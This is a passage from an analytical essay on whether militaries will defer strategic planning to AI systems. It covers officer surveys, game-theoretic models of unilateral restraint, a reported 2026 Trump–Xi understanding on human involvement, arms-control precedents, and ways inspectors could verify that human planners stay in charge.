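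The same survey asked officers whether an advanced AI could run a limited, precisely defined operation by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. They were to assume that the law allowed such uses and that other NATO members had approved them, which removed two common reasons for saying no. Many replied that people must keep decisions that affect human lives. Others saw no harm in an AI giving an order when there was practically no alternative, or thought it could give orders to machines but not to people.

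Such limits would matter a great deal if AI mainly took over decisions at the top. In the War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke say that the decisions in question are much more likely to be strategic than about whether to kill someone. If they are right, an officer who objected only to a machine pulling the trigger would not be resisting the more likely use of AI.

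The evidence on younger people in uniform is mixed. In November 2023 Lushenko ran his second experiment on nearly 500 American students in officer training and found that they trusted AI more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. But the West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians, also expressed more scepticism about AI. When Kahn and colleagues asked both groups whether AI is more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27. The three years between the surveys may explain part of the gap.

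Cadets may also take a machine's advice on questions that officers say people must answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a talking robot adviser that had a human face and 21 with a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with about four million.

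After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. There was almost no difference between those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answers. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. Listening to advice also isn't the same as deferring to it, and the cadets gave reasons for their choices. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that future officers will see a machine's advice about who should die as an intrusion.

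### Orders, promotions and lost practice

Huntington's theory gives officers only a limited right to refuse orders. Under what he called *objective civilian control*, a government leaves military matters to its officers, and they stay out of politics. They may argue against a policy, but if the government insists, they should carry it out as well as they can. He made an exception for orders that are absurd by military standards and have no political purpose, such as Hitler's instructions on where to put individual battalions.

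An order to follow an AI planner would change how a staff draws up plans, which is a military question, but it would also let a machine choose the country's risks, which is a political one. A government that lost patience could replace its senior officers, as Gates did in the drone dispute and Xi has done for other reasons. Lushenko accepts that American officers may have to adopt AI if their leaders order it, but points out that senior officers have some freedom in how they develop it and train people to use it. They could use that freedom to protect careful review or just to delay adoption.

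Ambition can change officers' minds without any order, as it did when only aviators could command American aircraft carriers. Hegseth's AI strategy measures how much the military uses its AI systems, so commanders who want to look successful will have a reason to use them. Staff colleges could have a similar effect. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) calls for war games with AI to become the default in every planning exercise at the US Army's staff college from the 2026–27 academic year. If the army agreed, a major who preferred to plan without AI would look old-fashioned to the instructors grading her.

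Loss of skill could weaken resistance more permanently, because officers need judgment of their own to defend it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat expect officers who defer to AI to lose the intuition that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. According to Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI*, officers develop judgment partly by working out decisions from doctrine, which forces them to reconstruct the situation. A language model can give them the answer without that work, so they may approve "a decision they never had to understand".

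Some military leaders share this worry. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains differently, and that they must stay able to criticise what it shows them. Washington Technology reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people came to rely on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The participants were not commanders, and nobody seems to have followed officers for long enough to see whether they lose the ability to command.

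AI might also teach officers to plan. Students at the US Army's staff college used AI in a war game in November 2025, and Defense.info reports that it helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes work at the college in which players using AI identified many more risks and alternative courses a plan might take, although people still had to catch the AI's fabrications and errors. Students may learn more than they would alone if they write their own plans before comparing them with the AI's, but if they start with the AI's plan, they may finish sooner and learn less.

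Any harm from learning to plan with AI would take decades to reach the senior ranks. Today's generals learned to plan before language models existed, and a lieutenant who joins in 2026 is unlikely to become a general before about 2050. Professional resistance may therefore weaken as AI planners improve and governments become more tempted to defer to them.

Examinations may not reveal the loss. In February 2026 an AI system took a mock US Army War College oral examination, including questions on allied strategy, and earned an A-minus in all three categories. In Abbott's terms, a profession will find it harder to claim work as its own if a machine can pass its final examination. One response in Small Wars Journal was that staff colleges should concentrate on judgment rooted in experience, on the grounds that no training data can reproduce it. That is sensible if officers do gain such judgment,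 but the colleges would need a better way to test for it.

### Setting the machine's aims and answering for them

Officers could keep their professional identity by redefining their job. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners and lawyers, predicts that AI will reshape military identity, command posts and ways of operating. The military managers Janowitz described are a precedent, because their authority came from running an organisation rather than leading troops in combat. In the redefined job, officers would tell AI systems what to achieve and what to avoid, and would answer for the results.

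Filler defends this role by comparing it to command of a ship. If a US Navy ship collides with another through negligence while the captain is asleep, the navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler argues that a commander who lets a machine carry out her intentions likewise delegates the execution but keeps the responsibility. As machines become more capable, she has to state her aims more clearly and better understand the limits of her tools.

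The comparison is limited because a captain can question her officers, watch them handle the ship and draw on her own years of standing watch, while a general who had never planned a campaign without AI would lack the experience to judge the planner. The general could tell it to hold the capital for a month and accept blame if the plan failed, without knowing that the plan depended on abandoning the southern port. Filler recognises the danger that commanders will become passive and that senior leaders will use a machine's output to shift blame onto their subordinates.

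Accountability would restrain deference if it made officers insist on understanding what they signed. Officers are more likely to do so if they expect to explain their reasoning as well as accept punishment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to require written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, exercises in which subordinates challenge the reasoning, and records of possible bias. They also want officers to be able to fall back on methods that don't need computers. A language model could write the written account, so an examiner would have to question the officer in person about why she rejected the other plans.

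The values that make officers want to command can also lead them to defer to AI. Officers learn to win and to protect their soldiers, and several of the Finnish officers thought that limiting AI to routine tasks would mean deliberately weakening their own forces. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a familiar human process over a less proven but more precise and tightly constrained AI system is still morally responsible, because she accepts harm she could have avoided. If the island's general came to believe that her corrections were getting soldiers killed, she might feel a duty to stop making them. Whether she was right would depend on how well the planner performed against an enemy who had studied it, and she would need her own judgment to find out.

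## Whether rivals can believe a unilateral promise of restraint

A government practices unilateral restraint when it keeps human officers in charge of strategy without a matching promise from its rivals. It may do this to avoid the harm that deferring to AI would do to its own side, for example by leading it to follow a plan that the enemy has learned to exploit. It may also want to persuade a rival that it need not defer either.

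Only the second purpose requires anyone to believe the promise. If the island republic keeps its human planners because it distrusts its AI, it benefits even if the neighbour thinks it has dismissed them. It may even benefit more, because the neighbour could waste months rehearsing against an AI that doesn't make the final decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits to manage the risks of AI in nuclear operations, and states that international agreements on AI would be hard to verify.

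### When being believed helps

In the contest for 100, being believed helps in some games and hurts in others. Suppose the neighbour becomes certain that the republic will hold back:

| Game | The neighbour's best reply | The republic's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defer | 35 |
| Chicken | Defer | 35 |
| Assurance game | Hold back | 50 |
| Restraint is dominant | Hold back | 50 |

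In the prisoner's dilemma, the neighbour defers whatever it believes, so the republic gets 35 by keeping its promise instead of the 40 it would get by deferring too. In chicken, the promise can do real damage, because a neighbour that was hesitating for fear that both sides might defer can now defer safely.

The promise is most useful in the assurance game, where the neighbour holds back if it thinks the chance that the republic has deferred is below 37.5 percent. The republic therefore doesn't have to prove its restraint beyond doubt. If the neighbour started at 50 percent, evidence that lowered its estimate to 35 percent would be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point about a bigger promise, that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think it would be very hard to make rivals certain of this,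 but partial reassurance might still stop a rival from starting a war to prevent American dominance.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A credible commitment is a promise that rivals believe because breaking it would be difficult, visible or damaging to whoever made it. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to show how states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). The usual example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Because the army can't retreat, the enemy believes it will stand and fight.

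*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can *tie their hands* by exposing themselves to a penalty if they break their word, typically the anger of their own public. Or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

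Sinking costs is a poor way to make a promise of restraint believable. Suppose the neighbour will defer unless the republic convinces it not to. If the republic succeeds and is honest, it gets 50 instead of 40, so the neighbour's trust is worth 10 to it. If it plans to defer in secret, it gets 55 instead of 40, so the same trust is worth 15. A dishonest republic would therefore spend more to win that trust than an honest one would, and the neighbour cannot tell them apart by how much money they spend in advance. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about powerful AI.

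Tying hands is better in principle because the penalty falls only on a side that breaks its promise. Secretly deferring gains the dishonest republic 5, so any penalty above 5 would deter it if the neighbour were certain to find out. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the penalty would have to exceed 25, which is half of what each side expects from the whole contest.

It is unclear who would impose such a penalty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a hawkish public has little reason to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to an adversary. He cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found public disapproval can make assurances credible, so the evidence is mixed. Allies might object, but those who feared the same neighbour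 might be glad the republic was fighting better.

A government could also signal restraint through what Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls a *reducible cost*, which it pays at the start and can partly recover later, depending on what it does. In his experiments, even low reducible costs could improve credibility, while other kinds of signal had to be expensive. CSET gives investment in more interpretable AI models as an example. A corps of human planners might work the same way. Suppose the corps costs the republic 16, and a government that uses it to judge plans recovers 8 through better decisions. An honest government then pays a net 8, less than the 10 that the neighbour's trust is worth to it. A cheat that leaves the planners idle pays the full 16, more than the 15 it stands to gain.

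### Why human judgment is hard to promise

Neither satellite photographs nor signed orders can show the neighbour whether the republic's general still judges her planner's plans. Software also changes faster than weapons. A missile force takes years to build, but an overnight update could turn a planner that waits for the general's code into one that sends orders without it. Patell and Guest note that rivals would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about behave as promised and that the country has no others. The second claim is especially hard to prove. The republic could let visitors examine its planner for a month and still be unable to show that it had no second one in another building.

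Official secrecy makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. The United States protects its most sensitive military technology in *special access programs*, and the secretary of defense can restrict knowledge of some of them to a few members of Congress and their staff. A Chinese analyst who read an American promise to limit AI's role in campaign planning might suspect that the best AI planner was in one of these programs.

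Even a sincere government can be wrong about whether a person or a machine is deciding. After a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they could fire, and believed that this had restored human control. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, an officer then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft.

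Promises of restraint are also weak evidence of intent while AI planners perform poorly. None of the companies' tools at Nellis was ready for operational use, so a government that promised in 2025 to keep its officers deciding was giving up very little. Its promise would be tested when it had a planner that won every exercise. Yoder finds the same difficulty with any state whose power is growing. Such a state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whether or not it means to cooperate later, so its good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. Leaders also change, and Yoder quotes Fearon's warning that it is hard to bind a government far into the future.

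### What earlier promises achieved

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them. China affirmed human control of the decision in a joint statement with the United States in 2024. Outsiders can't check any of these promises, but they are fairly easy to believe because leaders want to keep that power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to hand over such decisions, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The same self-interest protects human judgment over campaigns less well, because a leader could keep the decision to go to war and still follow a machine's plan for fighting it.

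President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 shows how a sincere promise can fail to persuade a rival. The United States ended its offensive programme and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were continuing their work in secret.

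Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still achieved its other purpose, which was to rid the United States of dangerous stocks it hardly needed. His advisers doubted that germs would be of much use in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It did not have to trust Moscow to benefit. Similarly, a government that kept human planners because its AI was easy to exploit would benefit without having to trust its rivals.

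The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 went much better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took many thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. It helped that the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments feared losing control of the weapons. Bush also gave Gorbachev something concrete to match. Host governments can see nuclear shells being removed from bases in Europe, but outside observers can't see whether a general still reads her plans.

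China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Foreign analysts have given this promise some credence, mainly because China for decades had a small arsenal and was widely thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, which made a Chinese surprise attack difficult. The promise has not changed, but American doubts about it have grown as China has built more missiles and moved towards being able to launch them on warning of an attack. A promise to keep human planners would probably lose credibility in the same way if the planning staff shrank, even if the government kept repeating it.

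### Making deference costly or visible

If a promise of restraint were written into law, rivals would have more warning of a change than if it were a minister's order, because the legislature would have to vote. Most American proposals concern weapons. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The group draws partly on research into how quickly people in automated cars understand the road around them. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture, and after about seven, extra time helps much less. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that had to respond immediately would be exempt.

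The group accepts that a five-second minimum makes oversight possible but does not guarantee it. Such a rule at least leaves a record that someone could check, but five seconds is too short for a general to review a campaign plan. Even a six-hour minimum would help little if she didn't use the time to review the plan. A law on planning would do more good if it required a staff that could write a different plan, and regular tests of that ability.

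Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a collection of reports on failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had come only from the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

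A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to the standard that a promise about strategy would need to meet. For what it calls high-consequence decisions, the bill requires designated people with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). These decisions include nuclear targeting and some cyber operations but not campaign planning. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, says some military command decisions are too consequential for machines, but none of her bill's three bans covers campaign planning. Congress could pass all of these provisions and still leave the Pentagon free to defer to AI on strategy.

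Careless wording can also leave gaps in a law. Patell and Guest give the example of a 2014 war powers bill that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-directed weapons might fall outside the bill because it involved no service members and ended in a day. They add that new rules meant to reassure rivals can alarm them instead, because rivals may conclude that the government has a powerful new system to regulate.

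A doctrine manual costs little to publish, but training thousands of officers to follow it takes years. The neighbour's spies could compare the republic's manual with its exercises and staff college courses. If the manual required two human-written plans and the exercises produced none, the neighbour would learn that the republic was not following its doctrine, whatever its leaders said. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI that asks states to maintain acceptable levels of human judgment. Lawfare's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) warned that the declaration could easily fail without a significant American effort to win support. Sixty countries have since endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but its language is too broad to establish whether a particular headquarters is complying.

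The republic could invite officers from a neutral country to its exercises as inspectors. They would slip a faulty plan into the AI system's output and report whether the staff noticed. This would be better evidence than a signed promise, but the staff might behave well only while the inspectors were there, and the inspectors would probably have to leave when a war began. They would also see how the republic plans to defend itself, and the republic could hardly risk that if its neighbour might learn what they knew.

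Patell and Guest suggest a more drastic arrangement in which a country keeps many of its AI chips abroad and uses them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke its promise. They call this idea speculative. Using it for an AI military planner would be dangerous, because an enemy could disable the AI by cutting the connection or threatening the host.

The republic could make its headquarters depend on human planners, so that deferring to an AI would be slow and obvious. The AI planner would have no electronic link to the brigades, officers would have to write the orders themselves, and brigade commanders would expect those officers to explain them. Removing the human planners would then mean laying cables, retraining the brigades and telling thousands of people, some of whom would leak the change. If that took six months, the neighbour could check every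 few months and would have to trust the republic only between checks.

This would prevent direct AI command more reliably than it would prevent routine approval, because officers could still copy the AI's plan into their orders without thinking. It is still the most promising of these measures. The neighbour can also see that the republic has its own military reasons to keep a staff that can plan without the system.

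### Telling an enemy where to press

If the neighbour believes the promise, it also learns how the republic will fight. If only the general may move the reserve, the neighbour can stage feints faster than she can assess them, jam her communications or try to kill her. Yoder regards this kind of exposure as one reason that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on doing so, but many ways of proving peaceful intentions leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to use them.

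The republic can roughly estimate this risk. Suppose that without a promise both sides will defer and get 40 points each. If the republic promises restraint and keeps its word, it gets 50 if the neighbour follows and 35 if it doesn't, so the promise is worthwhile if the chance that the neighbour follows is above one in three. Now suppose the neighbour can use what it has learned to take 4 points from the republic whether or not it follows. The republic's payoffs fall to 46 and 31, and the chance has to be above three in five.

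Fujimoto and Benz suggest that nations insist on human control of their adversaries' forces. They fear that autonomous systems pursuing military objectives without human compassion would be more dangerous than the adversary's officers. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, and the United States was fortunate in 1983 that its adversary had a person in his job. Their suggestion gives a rival a reason not to put pressure on a state that keeps humans in command.

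But the neighbour might welcome the republic's promise simply because it prefers a slower opponent. Of the 15 points that a state loses when its rival alone defers, 10 come from facing a stronger opponent. If the neighbour urged the republic to keep its generals, the republic couldn't easily tell whether the neighbour was worried about accidental war or wanted that advantage.

The shared danger does discourage the neighbour from pressing too hard. Suppose both sides are holding back, and the neighbour could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent by overwhelming the republic's headquarters with feints. If the pressure drove the republic to hand its decisions to AI, and the neighbour did the same, each side's chance of winning would be 40 percent. Pressing improves the neighbour's odds only if the chance of this outcome is below about 29 percent. A neighbour that believed the republic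 could never switch to AI would put that chance at zero and press freely, so a promise of restraint is easiest to exploit when it looks unbreakable.

The republic could say that its promise would lapse if, for instance, the neighbour attacked its headquarters. That would give the neighbour some reason to spare the people it wants in control, but it would also give the republic an excuse to defer to AI as soon as the first bomb fell. Revealing less would be safer. The republic can publish the rule that people choose its aims and place its reserves, while keeping secret how long they take to decide, who their deputies are and which decisions they have already made.

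Deferring to an AI wouldn't remove the problem of predictability, since an enemy might rehearse against a copy of it. The objection to restraint is most serious for decisions that have to be made within minutes, because that is when pressure on a human staff works best. It is much weaker for decisions about a war's aims or where to station brigades weeks before a landing, which an enemy can't rush with a few hours of feints.

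## Agreements between rivals to keep humans deciding

A state gives up less by keeping its generals in charge of strategy if its rival does the same. The United States and China came closest to such a bargain in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the American account, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

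The most detailed account comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke to the television channel CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

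These descriptions would restrict a military to very different degrees. Suppose the island's neighbour uses an AI to plan its invasion. If humans must take part in every military decision the AI makes, an officer has to approve each change of plan, even a new route for a fuel convoy. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, the neighbour's president can approve the invasion and then let the AI run it. A ban on autonomy in major actions might stop the AI from later moving three brigades along the coast, depending on whether the move counts as a new action or as part of the invasion.

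Bessent did not define "major". A government could judge whether an operation is major by the number of troops, the target or the danger of a wider war. Two patrol boats are a tiny force, but they could start a war by entering the republic's waters. A cyberattack on the republic's power stations might involve no troops. Sending half a fleet to another ocean harms nobody directly, but it may decide whether an ally survives.

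The word "involved" is just as vague, since a general who approves plans without reading them is still involved. As Bessent described it, the agreement would restrict direct AI command but allow routine approval of plans that nobody has examined. A military could therefore defer to AI on strategy and still comply.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and to make sure that it always stays under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account, but a Chinese official could, without contradicting Xi, later deny that China had accepted any limit on its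 forces.

Trump's own description was also weaker than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same day, the two leaders issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists four points from it: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and an old vow against nuclear war. None concerns AI, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

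*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of late November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding may still do some good. An American officer who objected to giving an AI planner a direct link to the brigades could now cite the president. A Chinese officer could cite Xi's call for human control, which is probably a safer argument in the PLA than saying the software is unreliable.

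### From one decision to all major operations

The United States and China began with a much narrower promise in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported that commitment in nearly the same words. On military AI in general, the two leaders said only that countries should develop it prudently and responsibly.

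AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. When Xi went to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue after Trump's preferred name for the technology. They also agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

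Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 10 November, Bessent expected the US and China to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In two years, the subject grew from one decision to every major military operation, and the wording became less exact. This is probably because the promise on nuclear weapons let both leaders keep a power they valued, while a precise limit on AI in conventional war might require them to give up an advantage. The rivalry continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent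 told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that defined "major" and "involved" would be more useful than another general statement, because each government could quote the definitions to the other.

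### Which other talks cover campaign planning

Most states have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. In February 2026, representatives of 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on the responsible use of military AI. Only 35 states signed the final declaration, whose principles include human responsibility and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign, although both had endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023.

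The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not. If he is right, a voluntary declaration can't solve the problem. It might help in an assurance game, where each state would accept limits if it trusted the others to do the same. But it would have to reassure states about the rivals they fear most, and the two strongest military powers did not join.

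States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and other arms. A group of government experts had to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 on what a new agreement might contain. Their working definition, like the American one, covers systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, so an agreement based on it would leave out software that only plans campaigns. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

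On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which is an advantage over A Coruña. The compact's provisions on human oversight could cover military planning, but Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, and governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on technology.

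| Effort | States | Would it cover campaign planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 signatories, without the United States or China | Yes, in general terms and without legal force |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China | Perhaps the launch of a major operation |
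| Geneva talks | Members of the weapons convention | No, only weapons |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | G20 members | Possibly, if it includes military AI |

The declaration with the best coverage lacks the states that matter most, and the one understanding between those states is the least precise.

### What makes arms control last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked for patterns in past attempts to restrict weapons. They concluded that success depends on whether states want a restriction and whether they can make it work. States are more likely to want a restriction when a weapon has little military value, or when people think it especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. A restriction works better when it draws a clear line, when states can tell whether others are complying, and when only a few states have to agree.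 Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that narrower agreements may be possible.

A ban on strategic deference does badly on most of these conditions:

| Condition | How a ban on strategic deference does |
|---|---|
| Little military value | Unclear. The ban would be cheap if officers can review plans without delay, and expensive if AI planners beat reviewed ones |
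| Widespread horror | Weak. Many people fear uncontrolled war, but a badly reviewed plan produces no distinctive victims |
| A clear line | Poor. The same signature can follow a day's study or none |
| Visible compliance | Poor. Satellites cannot photograph a staff's judgment |
| Few states needed | Fair. The United States and China could start, but weaker states may have stronger reasons to defer |

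A submarine rule that failed in the Second World War shows why a clear and visible line matters. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. A submarine that surfaced to obey the rule lost surprise, its main advantage. The rule broke down in the Atlantic, and within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

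Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none of them used it on the battlefields of Europe. Gas was less useful than submarines, and each side expected the other to retaliate in kind. The economist Thomas Schelling added that "no gas" is an unusually simple rule, while a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

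A promise not to defer looks more like the submarine rule. The state keeps its AI planner and promises to use it more slowly, and in a crisis it may decide that the delay is too dangerous. Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent than it was with gas, because an army knows at once when it is attacked with gas, while the republic's general could fight for weeks without learning whether a person or a machine had written the enemy's plan.

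Rivals could get closer to the simplicity of "no gas" by agreeing to preserve the conditions that make human judgment possible, instead of promising to exercise it. The neighbour and the republic might each promise to keep a minimum number of planning officers, to build no electronic link through which an AI planner can send orders to brigades, and to let only named leaders approve certain operations. Inspectors can count officers, trace cables and read a list of names, though this would not prove that anyone was thinking. A government that kept all of these promises could return to human planning quickly.

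A list of operations reserved for human decision would also define "major". It might include blockades and attacks on the other side's home territory, leaders, nuclear forces and early-warning satellites. A government is most likely to drop such limits when its rival has no equivalent limits, so a matching promise from the rival would help most here.

The parties would still have to want limits. China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A state that thinks it is behind in military AI could make the same argument, and one that thinks it is ahead might see no reason to stop. Agreement may be easiest before anyone knows whose AI planner is better, though a promise made that early would be little evidence that a state would keep it later.

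### How inspectors could check

Suppose the republic and its neighbour have both promised to keep human planners in charge. Three methods could each help one side verify part of the other's compliance.

Rival militaries could agree to open their command exercises to inspectors. The inspectors would choose a headquarters at short notice, give its staff an invented war on an invented map, plant errors in some of the AI's plans, and switch the software off halfway through. States in Europe accepted similar inspections near the end of the Cold War. Under an agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986, each had to admit up to three inspections of its military activities a year, at short notice and with no right to refuse, though those inspectors watched troops and tanks.

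The invented war would keep the republic's real plans secret, although a foreign inspector would still learn how quickly its staff works. The neighbour might keep one excellent staff for inspections, so the inspectors would have to choose the headquarters themselves. A single failure would prove little, because even a conscientious staff will miss some planted errors.

Each headquarters could keep every plan the AI produced, along with a record of when it arrived, which officers opened it, what they changed and which alternatives they considered. If a staff approved 200 plans in a row after four minutes each, inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious.

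A general would not show a rival her current plans, but she could publish a *cryptographic hash* of each day's records, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Nobody can work back from the string to the plans, and changing even a comma produces a different string. Two years later, when the plans are out of date, inspectors could read the records, recalculate the strings and confirm that nobody had altered the files since. This would not expose records that were false from the start, such as a log that shows six hours of review when a clerk had only left the plan open on a screen. The delay is another weakness, because a war could start and end before the inspection.

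**Technical checks.** Engineers could check whether the planner can send an order without an officer's code, and trace its connections to the brigades. They could also hash the software and check later whether it had changed. This is the best way to detect direct AI command in a system the inspectors know about, but it would do little to detect routine approval by officers or a second, hidden planner. A finished model needs far less equipment to run than to train, so a hidden copy would be much harder to find than a missile silo.

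| Method | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected exercises | Whether a staff can catch bad plans and write its own | Whether it does so in ordinary work or in war |
| Preserved records | Suspicious habits, such as approving every plan within minutes | False entries, or whether an officer thought about what she opened |
| Technical checks | Whether a known planner can issue orders alone | A hidden planner, a later update or unread approvals |

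Inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. Suppose a state gains 5 by deferring in secret but would lose 20 if discovered, because its rival would then defer as well and its allies would trust it less. The chance of detection must exceed 5/20, or 25 percent, to deter it. Each method may fall short of that on its own, but if each of the three independently had a 10 percent chance of exposing a cheat, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

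False accusations make the task harder. If inspectors would wrongly accuse an honest state 10 percent of the time, that state also faces an expected loss of 2, so it gains less by being honest. The chance of catching a real cheat then has to exceed 35 percent. This is a serious problem for command exercises, where an honest staff can fail through bad luck or poor training. Missile inspectors had an easier job because they only had to check whether a banned missile was present.

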